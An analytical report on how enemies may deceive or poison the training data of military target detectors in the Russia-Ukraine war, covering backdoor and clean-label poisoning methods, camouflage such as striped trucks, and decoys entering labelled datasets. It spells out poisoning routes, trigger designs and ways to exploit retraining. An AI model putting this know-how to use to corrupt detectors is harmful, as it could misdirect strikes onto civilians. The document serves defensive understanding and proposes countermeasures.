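# Enemy deception and data poisoning aimed at the training data of military target detectors

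## How a target detector learns and where an opponent can reach its data

A military target detector is a computer model that searches images for objects such as tanks, trucks and launchers, draws a box around each one and names its class. It learns what each class looks like from a training set of images in which a human or machine annotator has labeled each object with a box and a class name. Many of those objects belong to the enemy, who chooses how to paint them, where to park them and whether to put dummies in their place. The enemy therefore has some influence over what the detector learns without breaking into any computer. How much harm it can do depends on which parts of the process it can reach.

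Training sets now draw heavily on real combat, and Ukraine and Russia have each announced that they train on images of the other's forces. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, says its Avengers Labs collection has 5 million annotated frames, most of them from the country's DELTA combat system. A detector trained on these frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, by the ministry's count, finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. Other models trained on the same data steer drones in the last stage of an attack. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reported that Britain signed an agreement in August 2026 to become the first foreign partner with access to the data. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*, describes a dataset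 for NATO and Ukrainian users that has taken in more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. According to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Russia's defence ministry runs a similar platform, which more than 40 organisations have joined.

### From one drone image to a working detector

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a truck parked at the edge of a wood. The video is stored on a server with thousands of hours of other footage. At thirty frames a second, most frames of a parked truck are near-duplicates, so engineers keep a few and drop the rest. An annotator then opens a frame and draws a box around the truck. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, write such a label as a row of five values: the class, then the coordinates of the box's upper left and lower right corners. For this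 truck the row might be (truck, 412, 230, 452, 250), a box 40 pixels wide and 20 high.

Few developers begin training with a blank model. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes building military detectors without open image collections or pretrained models as extremely time-consuming and sometimes impossible. Engineers usually take a model already trained on everyday photographs and continue its training on military images. For each image, the model predicts boxes and classes, and the training program measures how far they are from the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole training set many times.

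In that loop, the program checks the model's output only against the labels, so if the annotator wrote "car", it pushes the model towards "car". The program also reinforces the use of anything in the picture that helps the model reproduce the labels. If every truck in the set stands beside trees, or has a white square on its roof, the model may rely on the trees or the square. A shortcut is an incidental feature that a model uses in place of the object itself.

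Before the detector goes into service, engineers test it on labelled images that they held back from training. These usually come from the same footage as the training images. If the trucks in the training set all have white squares, the trucks in the test set do too, and a detector that relies on the square passes.

A detector makes more errors when snow falls, crews hang new nets or an unfamiliar launcher arrives, because the new pictures are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training set. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the US National Security Agency and other agencies treats this drift as normal and advises developers to retrain regularly on current data. The Ukrainian ministry adds new frames to its collection continuously. Every round of retraining gives an opponent another chance to influence what the detector learns. The guidance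 also offers a rule of thumb that gradual decline suggests drift, while abrupt change suggests tampering. An army at war can hardly rely on this, since an opponent may repaint a whole fleet in a week for ordinary reasons.

### Four ways to be wrong

A classifier, the simpler kind of image model, gives one class name to a whole picture, so its only possible error is a wrong name. A detector names each object and draws a box around it, so it can miss a truck, label it a civilian car, put the box in the wrong place or report a truck on empty ground. *ODPure* (2026), a paper on removing hidden faults from detectors, attributes their larger attack surface to this double task. Each error can help an opponent in a different way. A missed truck survives, and one labelled a civilian car may survive too. A misplaced box can send a munition into a neighbouring field, and a false detection can waste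 a munition on empty ground.

Each failure also has a matching error in the labels. *Universal Noise Annotation* (Ryoo, Jo and colleagues, 2023) introduced these errors at random into COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, then trained a common detector on the result and measured the loss in average precision. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. With clean labels, the detector scored 37.4.

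| Failure | Matching label error | Points lost at a 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Another class name on the box | 2.4 |
| Wrong place | Corners of the box shifted | 2.0 |
| Missed object | No label on a real object | 1.3 |
| Invented object | A box around nothing | 0.9 |

With all four kinds of error present at 20% each, the score fell by 10.8 points, much more than the sum of the losses from each kind alone. At 40% each, the score dropped to 1.0, making the detector useless. The detector tolerated random errors in class names fairly well, losing about a fifteenth of its score when a fifth of the names were wrong. An opponent would therefore need to add a great many random label errors to ruin a detector, though a deliberate attacker could choose more damaging ones.

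### Evasion and data poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks first by when they happen. Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a finished model to cause errors. Data poisoning changes what the model learns by adding or altering training images or labels.

Evasion leaves the detector itself unchanged. For example, a crew might fasten a patterned panel over the cab of its truck so that the enemy's detector no longer finds the truck. When the panel comes off, the detector can find the truck again.

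An army could poison an enemy's detector by painting a white square on the roof of every one of its trucks and leaving the squares there for a season while enemy drones film. The enemy's annotators would label each truck correctly, but the detector would learn to rely on the square. Once the army painted over the squares, the detector would begin to miss the trucks. This time the fault would be in the detector, and it would last until somebody retrained it on different pictures.

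In either case, an opponent needs only a truck and something to put on it, so a photograph of an odd object on a vehicle, or of tyres on a parked aircraft, is not enough to tell which is happening. Showing that poisoning occurred would require evidence that the odd pictures entered a training set and that a detector trained on them behaved differently from one trained without them.

### Aims and means

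The crudest aim of poisoning is to make a detector so poor that its owner stops using it. A narrower aim is to cause errors on a single class, such as one type of launcher, while the detector handles everything else well. The third is to plant a backdoor, also called a trojan, which is a learned fault that has no effect until a chosen pattern or object, the trigger, appears in the picture. NIST observes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to alter both the training data and, later, the scene or image that the finished model examines, because the trigger must appear in both.

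Some of these aims are easier to detect by testing than others. General degradation lowers a detector's ordinary test scores. Liezenga and colleagues expect extensive testing to also catch a detector that fails completely on one class, which seems right as long as the testers score each class separately and use clean images. A detector with a backdoor can pass even a careful test if no test image contains the trigger.

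Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared label flipping with a backdoor attack on small classifiers. Label flipping lowers general accuracy by giving training objects the wrong class or, in a detector's training set, leaving them unlabelled. When 20% of the training images of handwritten digits had wrong labels, a simple statistical model's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. For the backdoor, they stamped a small white square in the corner of 20% of the images and relabelled those images as zeros. The model's accuracy on clean digits was still 89.8%, but it classified 98.8% of the stamped test digits as zeros. These results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a military detector, but a backdoor is harder to notice because it is designed to leave accuracy on clean images almost unchanged.

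An opponent can alter the scene, the image file or the label. Altering the scene means using paint, panels or dummies before the camera records anything. Altering the file means editing pixels afterwards, and altering the label means changing the box or class name but not the picture. In most backdoor experiments the attacker changes both file and label. For example, Chan and colleagues made objects vanish by pasting a pattern onto objects of one class in the training images and deleting those objects' labels. Clean-label poisoning alters only the images and leaves labels that look correct, so an attacker can plant a backdoor even when the annotators work honestly. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, left every label untouched, altered 5% of the images in COCO, and made objects vanish or appear on cue in more than 92% of attempts.

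### Putting numbers on an attack

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered. If the attacker has altered 50 of 1,000 training images, the rate is 5%.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model errs as the attacker intended. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends it from classifiers to detectors by counting the test images with a trigger that produce the intended error, whether a missed object or a wrong class. If testers show a detector 200 trucks with the trigger and it labels 120 of them as cars, the attack success rate is 60%. That figure needs to be compared with the result for the same trucks without the trigger. If the detector still labels 20 of them as cars, then 10 of the 60 percentage points are not due to the trigger.

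F1 measures how well the detector does its ordinary job. Take a clean test with 100 trucks, in which the detector draws 90 boxes marked "truck" and 80 of them are right. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 80/90, or 0.89. Its recall, the share of real trucks that it found, is 80/100, or 0.80. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80) ≈ 0.84

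A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector with either very low precision or very low recall scores badly.

A detector's box counts as correct if it overlaps the labelled box enough. Testers divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and often require a result of at least 0.5. If the detector draws the 40-by-20 box from the example above 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 600 square pixels and together cover 1,000, so the overlap is 0.6 and the box counts as correct.

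An attacker planting a backdoor wants a high attack success rate, a low poisoning rate and an F1 score close to that of a clean detector. A high success rate means much less if it required poisoning a third of the training set, or if F1 fell far enough to reveal the attack.

### What each level of access permits

The most dangerous opponent has someone inside the labelling or storage chain. An insider can carry out every kind of poisoning, including label flipping aimed at a single class and backdoors with false labels. An insider can also see what the training set contains, and so judge how many images to alter. The joint guidance tells developers to guard data against insiders from the moment it arrives. Labelling is often contracted out. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), whose Maven targeting algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling", has awarded one company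 a labelling contract worth up to $708 million, according to Breaking Defense. Ukraine bars companies whose owners or managers have ties to Russia from Avengers Labs, but this screens the users of the data and does not check each label.

An opponent without an insider may still be able to place files in public collections. If it publishes a complete dataset of its own, it controls both the images and the labels. Chan and colleagues assume an attacker who releases a poisoned dataset online in this way and never touches the training process. If the opponent controls only some of the images that another party's collection links to, for instance by buying an expired web domain, it can alter the files but usually cannot change the labels, which limits it to clean-label poisoning. Buying such a domain can cost as little as $60, according to the joint guidance. An army that labels its own combat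 footage carefully is still exposed if its pretrained model came from elsewhere. Chan and colleagues found that further training on clean images did not remove their backdoors.

To use a backdoor planted through a public image collection, an opponent has to bring the trigger to the battlefield. Many published attacks add faint noise to the image while the detector is in use, which Liezenga and colleagues consider unrealistic against well-protected military cameras and networks. They think a printed patch on a tank or building is more plausible. A drone would have to be able to make out such a trigger from a distance, in whatever light there is.

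The opponent with the least access cannot edit files or labels and can only change what the camera films. It can add a shortcut to the scene, like the white squares, which enters the training set even when the other side's annotators label the images correctly. In principle it can plant a backdoor the same way, by marking civilian cars that the other side's drones often film, waiting for the detector to associate the mark with cars, and then putting the mark on trucks. It can also cause false labels without an insider, when an annotator mistakes a dummy launcher for a real one or overlooks a truck under a net.

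Scene access gives the opponent very little control over how many poisoned frames enter the training set, because the opponent does not know which frames the side training the detector will keep. Poisoning 5% of a set of 5 million frames means poisoning 250,000, though far fewer might be enough for a rare class with only a handful of pictures. Cheng and colleagues edited their images digitally, with more precision than anyone can achieve by painting real objects, so their 92% figure should not be used to estimate what staged scenes could achieve.

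Yet attackers have poisoned other systems with only weak access. NIST's short list of real poisoning incidents has no military detector on it. It includes a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted within a day, mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter, and ransomware samples submitted to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, until it misclassified the whole ransomware family. None of these attackers needed insider access. They sent ordinary inputs to systems that kept learning from the inputs they received, much as a detector does when its owner retrains it on recent drone footage.

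## Tyres on Russian bombers and striped paint on Russian trucks

Since 2023, Russian crews have laid tyres on bombers and later painted trucks in bold black-and-white patterns, apparently to confuse computer vision. Both measures need only scene access, and both look at first like simple evasion. However, if Ukraine retrains its detectors on footage of striped trucks, the detectors may come to depend on the stripes.

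### Tyres at Engels-2

On 28 August 2023 a commercial satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber with tyres on its wings and along the top of its fuselage at Engels-2, a Russian air base some 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. Ukrainian long-range drones had already attacked the base many times. Tyres soon appeared on Tu-160 bombers there too, and on other types of aircraft, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*.

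The War Zone, a US defence news site, argued from the start that the tyres were more likely meant to confuse missile seekers than to serve as improvised armour against drones, as some observers thought. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, whose seekers take an infrared picture near the end of the flight and compare it with a library loaded before launch. An aircraft covered in tyres would match its library picture less well.

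In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a public discussion of AI that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone presented this as American confirmation of Russia's purpose, but Moore described only an effect on models, without giving figures or naming Russia. The remark is decent evidence that a well-placed official thought the tyres confused some models, but weaker evidence of Russian commanders' intentions.

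The public accounts do not settle what kind of system the tyres were meant to fool. A seeker that compares the scene with a stored picture may have no training set, and its owner can fix it by loading a new picture. A trained detector needs new labelled photographs of the enemy's airfield, so the tyres could influence what a model learns only if the target was a detector of this kind.

### Striped trucks on the supply roads

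The trucks are a clearer case because the weapon their paint was meant to defeat does use a detector. In the first half of 2026, Ukraine began sending cheap drones against Russian supply vehicles far behind the front. In *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, Altman (2026) interviewed an officer of the First Corps Azov, the Ukrainian unit that developed the method. Each unit takes a stretch of road and sends drones to hunt along it, at ranges of up to 250 kilometres. One of these drones is the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene aircraft that reportedly costs $6,000.

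Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian drone designer, described how the Hornet searches for targets in the Russian news site Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* ("Myth of 'smart AI' in Ukrainian forces' Hornet drone dispelled", 2026). He said the drone flies a set distance to a road, turns along it, switches on its recognition system and looks for the types of object in its database. Kuzyakin had an interest in making the weapon sound simple, but his description fits an ordinary detector with a fixed list of classes. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said in September that most Hornet strikes over the previous three months had used AI guidance and targeting.

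Pictures of the painted trucks began to circulate in late May 2026. In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) identified two heavy models, the Ural and the KamAZ, and at least two patterns, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covered nearly every outer surface, including the wheels and tyres. The Russian site www1.ru reported that the scheme was meant to counter the Hornet's optical systems (*"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV*, 2026).

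Most reports called the paint "dazzle camouflage", after the patterns the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for warships in 1917. Those patterns made it hard for a submarine officer at a periscope to judge a ship's range and course before firing. A detector identifies a truck without estimating either. The Ukrainian site Defense Express raised this objection, as UNITED24 Media reported, and it seems right, so dazzle's record on ships is little guide to whether it can protect trucks.

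### Why a detector can miss a truck in plain sight

The obvious cues for a detector to learn on Russian vehicles would include forest-green paint and the letter "Z", a symbol of the invasion. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the dazzle patterns will certainly affect the detector's performance if they are missing from the training images.

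Detectors usually give each possible box a confidence score between 0 and 1 and discard every box below a threshold set by the developers. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a green KamAZ on a pale road normally scores 0.9. The even green surface and the long straight edges of the cab and cargo bed contribute to that score. White stripes break up the green and add dozens of strong edges that no truck in the training set had. The detector still reports the truck if the score drops to 0.7, but at 0.5 it discards the box, even though the truck is in full view of the camera.

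Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution". *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from his group, the Radionavigation Laboratory, calls the underlying weakness brittleness, meaning that models often rely on very specific features and fail when those features change.

None of this shows how far the score falls on a real Hornet. It might fall very little if the detector has learned to rely mainly on a truck's proportions or shadow. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) quotes the Russian Telegram channel Military Informant, which reported the paint and doubted that it would affect current AI.

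Developers could make the detector more tolerant of odd-looking trucks, but this would raise the risk of it classifying civilian vehicles as military. De Cubber pointed out that if you train an algorithm on military buses, you would not want it to extend the class to school buses. A narrow definition of the target protects civilian vehicles but also makes it easier to hide a military vehicle from the detector with a coat of paint.

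The painters probably can't test their patterns on the detector they are trying to fool. Russian forces captured and dismantled a Hornet in the spring but did not get the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. If they had the software, they could photograph a truck in twenty patterns, run the pictures through the detector and keep the pattern with the lowest score. Instead, they have to try patterns on some other detector and hope that the result carries over, or send trucks out and see which ones come back.

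### Repainting and retraining

Humphreys expects any particular pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its model on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, and Russia could then change the pattern, so Ukraine would have to retrain again. Repainting takes less work than retraining. A crew needs some white paint and an afternoon, whereas Ukrainian developers have to notice that drones are failing to detect trucks, find the footage, have annotators draw boxes around the vehicles, retrain the model, test it and load it onto the drones.

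Moore had made much the same complaint about the tyres two years earlier, saying that if a new model takes six months and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day, programmers are "spending inordinate amounts of time on computer vision with very little to gain". Branka Marijan, a researcher at Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, sees this as part of the appeal for Russia, because in a war of attrition even a trick that works briefly makes the other side put effort into adapting. Marijan's comments come from a France 24 article reposted by Modern Ghana as *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026).

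Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that "we are continuously adapting too", but declined to give specifics. RFE/RL suggested that the patterns might already be evolving, since a swirling design had turned up after the zebra stripes. The new design was probably not a response to retraining, because Newdick had recorded both designs by 1 June, within days of the first pictures, when Ukraine could hardly have gathered thousands of images and retrained its detectors on them. Crews were more likely trying out several designs from the beginning. So far the public record shows some repainting and a general assurance of adaptation, but no complete cycle in which Ukraine retrains its detectors and Russia changes its camouflage in response.

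The developers' half could be faster. Moore wanted soldiers who spot a change in the enemy's appearance to be able to label new images themselves and send them off to retrain the model. That could make the six months much shorter, but it would also let an opponent influence the model sooner, because fewer people would look at the odd pictures before the detector learned from them.

Developers can also prepare for new paint patterns before they appear. Newdick notes that they can train algorithms rapidly in a digital environment, so they could cover simulated trucks with thousands of random patterns. A detector trained on these images would get little help from colour and would be more likely to rely on shape. Newdick says it is unclear how well this would work against an endless supply of new patterns. A detector that recognises military trucks in any paint is also more likely to mistake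 a civilian truck for a military one.

### What a detector may learn from the stripes

Retraining is normally considered the cure for evasion, but it also adds images of the enemy's paint to the training set. The possible effects on the detector are inferred from how detectors learn, and nobody has reported observing them in a Ukrainian model.

Newdick remarks that nothing else on the battlefield looks like these trucks, and that developers could therefore train a drone to look for the pattern. Suppose Ukrainian engineers add 3,000 correctly labelled frames of striped trucks to the training set. Every striped object in the set is then a hostile truck, which makes the stripes an almost perfect clue to the label. The stripes are also bold and cover the whole vehicle, so they may well be easier to detect from the air than the shape of a cab. As with the white squares on truck roofs, the detector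 may simply learn that stripes mean "hostile truck".

The "Z" on Russian vehicles may already work this way. If De Cubber is right that detectors would learn to use the letter as a cue, Russian crews have been creating a shortcut for years without meaning to, and they can remove it by painting over the letter.

If a detector has learned to recognise Russian trucks by their stripes, Russia could try to exploit this by dropping the stripes. For an ordinary Ural or KamAZ the gain would probably be small, because Ukraine has years of footage of the same trucks in plain green, and the detector can learn from those frames as long as engineers keep them in the training set. Dropping the stripes would work better if the engineers retrained only on the newer frames of striped trucks, since models tend to lose old skills when they train only on new material. It would also work better for a new type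 of vehicle that had stripes in every picture Ukraine had of it.

Painting the stripes on things other than trucks looks more promising for Russia. A crew could paint a wreck, a shed or a few sheets of plywood beside the road so that the detector reports them as trucks. The old footage does not prevent this mistake, because it shows plenty of plain trucks but no striped sheds from which the detector could learn that stripes can appear on other things. Each false report would take up some of the operator's attention, and a strike on a decoy would waste a Hornet. Unlike a dummy weapon, a striped shed would not have to resemble the real thing in anything but its paint.

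Marijan comes closest to describing this danger, warning that a system trained too heavily on one pattern may start to pick out harmless lookalikes, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a print on the side of a building. The warning concerns accidents and is untested, but an opponent could exploit the same mechanism by creating the resemblance on purpose. Civilians could be harmed, since a detector that mistakes stripes for a military truck could direct a drone at a delivery van.

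This would count as data poisoning only if Russia meant to change what the detector learned. A crew that paints its truck to avoid being hit is attempting evasion, even if the detector later learns something wrong from pictures of it. The same paint would be poisoning if a commander kept striped trucks in front of Ukrainian cameras for a month to train the detector to associate stripes with trucks, and then painted the stripes on sheds instead.

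An engineer who anticipates this problem can reduce it considerably with little work. The shortcut depends on stripes appearing only on trucks, so the engineer can digitally add stripes to vans, sheds and bare ground in existing frames without labelling them as trucks. Stripes then no longer predict the truck label. Before the new model goes onto drones, testers can also check it on plain trucks and on striped objects that are not trucks.

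Russia has the access it would need for such an attack, but the press coverage of the trucks, most of it from June 2026, describes no case in which Russian crews removed or moved the stripes to exploit retraining. This is fairly weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a truck without its stripes looks like any other truck and nobody would photograph it for Telegram. Even the first step of the attack is unconfirmed, since Brave1 has not said whether striped trucks are in any training set.

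### Thermal cameras, human operators and missing figures

Paint may do little against a thermal camera, which records heat from the engine and body. Marijan says that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and that the patterns would offer very little protection if the drones rely mainly on the thermal picture. Nick Reynolds, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, adds that the effect depends on how the drone combines the two and on whether the paint itself changes the truck's heat signature. This objection may apply less to the Hornet. Janes, the defence publisher that Rozouvan writes for, describes its tracking system as optical, which suggests that it relies at least partly on the kind of picture that paint can change. Tyres could plausibly alter an infrared picture as well as a visible one, because they are solid objects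 lying on top of the aircraft and warm and cool at their own rate.

Human operators are another obstacle. Humphreys says that a person can easily see through the disguise, and Brave1 says that a human always authorises a strike. The Azov officer was less absolute, saying that the drone can find and attack a target without an operator but that the unit's policy leaves the decision to a person. An operator who watches one video feed continuously will notice a zebra-striped truck, but one who supervises several drones and waits for the software to flag something may never look at the frame in which the truck appeared. The paint is therefore most likely to work during the search, before anyone has picked a target, as Newdick also supposes.

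Stripes are worse than no camouflage when people are looking, because a striped truck is far more conspicuous than a green one. Newdick therefore thinks the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see it, even through a remote camera. That limits its use to roads that drones search largely on their own.

Ukrainian officers have dismissed the idea. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint "will not prevent us in any way from burning this equipment", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). A few days later, the Azov officer told Altman that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet, referring to nets and roadside gunners as well as paint. Both officers had good reason to say this even if it was untrue. Neither gave figures, and both spoke within two weeks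 of the first photographs.

There are also no figures on how well the tyres work. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck at four air bases and dealt a major blow to Russia's bomber fleet, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Judging the tyres by this attack would require knowing which aircraft carried them and whether a human pilot or an image-matching system guided each drone.

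Testing whether the stripes protect trucks would require comparing the shares of striped and plain trucks that drones hit on the same roads in the same weeks. If drones hit 10 of 100 plain trucks and 6 of 100 striped ones, the paint would seem to help, unless crews had used it only on trucks that travelled at night or behind nets. Neither army has published such a comparison. Ukraine may be able to make a rough one from its own strike videos, but the count would miss trucks that the drones never noticed.

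## Dummy weapons and mannequins in Ukraine

A decoy is a dummy or emitter made to be taken for real equipment or troops. An annotator fooled by a decoy gives it a false label, whereas one who labels a striped truck "truck" is still correct. Decoys are much older than detectors. Finabel (2025), an organisation of European armies, mentions the wooden "Quaker guns" of the American Civil War. In Ukraine, both sides use decoys in large numbers and train detectors on their drone footage.

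### Decoys on both sides of the front

*Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026), published by the German daily taz on 27 November, reports that Russia has imported dummy combat aircraft, helicopters, tanks, air defence systems, guns and rocket launchers worth about €110 million, mostly from China. The trade-data platform Import Genius concluded from the customs code that they were made of plastic sheeting. Even at an assumed €100,000 each, the money would have bought 1,100 full-size inflatables. taz reports that the dummies now imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and can deceive radar. A thermal camera might see through a coat of paint, but it is much less reliable at detecting a dummy with a heater inside.

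Russian crews also seem to have considered how drone operators search. On 2 December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* described a dummy of the Kozerog, a mobile launcher, that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade had found and filmed. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, said that when Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators look for the weapon responsible and may first find a dummy in plain view, while the real weapon is nearby under much better cover. Falin also described a damaged tank that the Russians had disguised as the one that had been firing. The working tank was in a separate shelter close by.

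Only the launcher could lead to a false label in a training set. The damaged tank is a real tank, so the label "tank" would be correct even if a drone wasted a munition on it.

In November 2026, the same kind of deception appeared with human figures. Leonov (2026), in *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions*, reported that Russian forces had placed mannequins in military gear along roads in occupied territory to imitate mobile air defence teams. The footage came from the Telegram channel Exilenova+, whose analysts thought the mannequins were "likely" a measure against AI drones that choose their own targets. This is a guess about motive, and the mannequins may just as well have been meant to deceive human pilots, because Ukrainian drone crews had been attacking real teams of this kind since at least May.

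Torubarova (2026), in *Офицер рассказал о помогшем продвижению российских войск трюке с манекенами в камуфляже* ("Officer describes trick with camouflaged mannequins that helped Russian troops advance"), retold an account from the military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda by a Russian officer with the call sign Irgiz. According to the officer, a column drove into view at Kostiantynivka with a tank in front and two or three armoured carriers behind it, with mannequins riding on top. Ukrainian gunners fired everything they had, he said, and gave away their positions. The account comes only from the Russian side, and the gunners had good reason to fire at a tank and armoured carriers whether or not anyone was sitting on them.

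Ukraine has used decoys since the early weeks of the war. *Next-Generation Decoys for the Marine Corps* (Rivero, 2024) opens with a video from that period, showing a Ukrainian trench line south of Kharkiv, as an example of mannequins used in battle. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden dummies of HIMARS, the American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles in a few weeks. Russian drones had spotted the dummies and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea.

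The most numerous decoys are drones. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, writes that since 2024 Russia has sent unarmed foam Gerbera and wooden Parodiya drones along with its armed Shaheds. Both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, a reflector that gives a small drone a radar signature close to a Shahed's. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of each swarm, but the Ukrainian statement the article links to gives a share of about 40%. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, counted 2,500 launches between 11 and 17 May 2026, including decoys. At those shares, 1,000 to 1,250 would have been decoys.

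That estimate is rough, because the mix changes constantly. Ukrinform's *Ігнат* (2026) reported in September that Russia was still combining Gerberas and other imitators with armed drones. In November, Ukrinform's *Росія запускає до 200 ударних дронів щоночі та понад 100 вдень* quoted the air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat as saying that jet drones made up as much as 95% of the total on some days and ordinary Shaheds up to 90% on others. Ukraine has its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to wear out Russian air defences. A Luneburg lens has no effect on a camera, so the success of these drones against radar is weak evidence of how they would affect image detectors. But cameras film them too, and someone has to decide how to label them.

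### How combat footage becomes labelled data

A decoy enters a training set only if a drone films it, engineers keep the frame and an annotator labels it. The first two steps are routine in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes how Ukraine's DELTA system collects intelligence from drones, satellites, fixed cameras and reconnaissance units. An attached application, Vezha, streams drone video to analysts, the Avengers AI looks for targets in the video, and another module sends the targets to strike units. According to Euromaidan Press's *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said Ukraine's annotated frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights and were already being used to train DELTA's automatic detection.

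The Avengers Labs collection includes many of the objects that both armies imitate with decoys. Antoniuk lists tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones, filmed by thousands of cameras and infrared sensors. Footage of a dummy launcher, a mannequin or a Gerbera could therefore contaminate a class that the detector is meant to learn.

Antoniuk does not say who draws the boxes or what annotators do when they suspect a dummy. They could label it "launcher", leave it without a box, or put it in a separate "decoy" class. Only the first choice teaches the detector that a dummy is a launcher. Many developers use an existing model to propose the boxes and have people correct them. If the Ukrainian team works this way, a detector that has mistaken a dummy for a launcher will propose the same wrong label on later frames, and a tired annotator may accept it.

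The Russian collection has a different weakness. *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* (Khomenko, 2026) reports that it holds video of the results of drone operations, including attacks by small first-person-view (FPV) drones. Pilots attack what they believe to be real, so strike videos will include the dummies that fooled them and few of those they recognized. A second drone can correct this if it films the aftermath and shows collapsed plastic where fuel should be burning, but an attack drone's own camera stops at impact, usually before anyone can tell whether the target was real.

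Russian developers upload their results to the service, which checks them for completeness and format. A correctly formatted box labeled "tank" around an inflatable decoy would pass both checks. The ministry has also drawn up a "standardized classifier", apparently a common list of object classes, but Khomenko does not say whether it includes dummies.

A wrong label in Ukrainian battlefield data can affect models built far from the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* indicates how many developers train on shared military data, and the government wants computer vision on every front-line drone. Janes (2026) quotes a defence source who said in August that Britain was considering the Avengers Labs data for "decision support and target identification functions". Germany made a similar agreement in April. Fedorov's platform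 lets partners train models without direct access to sensitive information. This is sensible security, but partners who cannot see the images cannot check whether a labelled launcher is a plywood decoy.

### How often decoys fool trained people

The share of decoys that end up with false labels depends on how well people can recognise them. The reports from Ukraine give successes, such as the ten cruise missiles, but not totals. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many dummies Russian drones filmed and how many of those the operators correctly ignored. The public cases are also a biased sample. The 42nd Brigade published a dummy that its operators had identified, and Irgiz told a newspaper about mannequins that had worked, but neither had much reason to publicise the opposite result.

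A US diplomat told the Washington Post in 2022 that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS launchers than the United States had sent. Some of those claims probably came from crews who mistook wooden dummies for real launchers, and others may have been propaganda. An annotator who relied on those crews' reports would have labelled the dummies as launchers.

The best-known attempt to check such claims on the ground followed NATO's 1999 air campaign in Kosovo. Yugoslav troops had set out fake guns made of logs on old truck wheels, and a fake missile launcher covered in metal-lined milk-carton paper. When the bombing ended in June, the Pentagon estimated that aircraft had hit about 120 tanks. NATO sent investigators to the strike sites and in September put the number at 93. In May 2000 Newsweek reported that an earlier US Air Force document listed only 14 destroyed tanks found on the ground. The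 Yugoslav army said it had lost 13 tanks.

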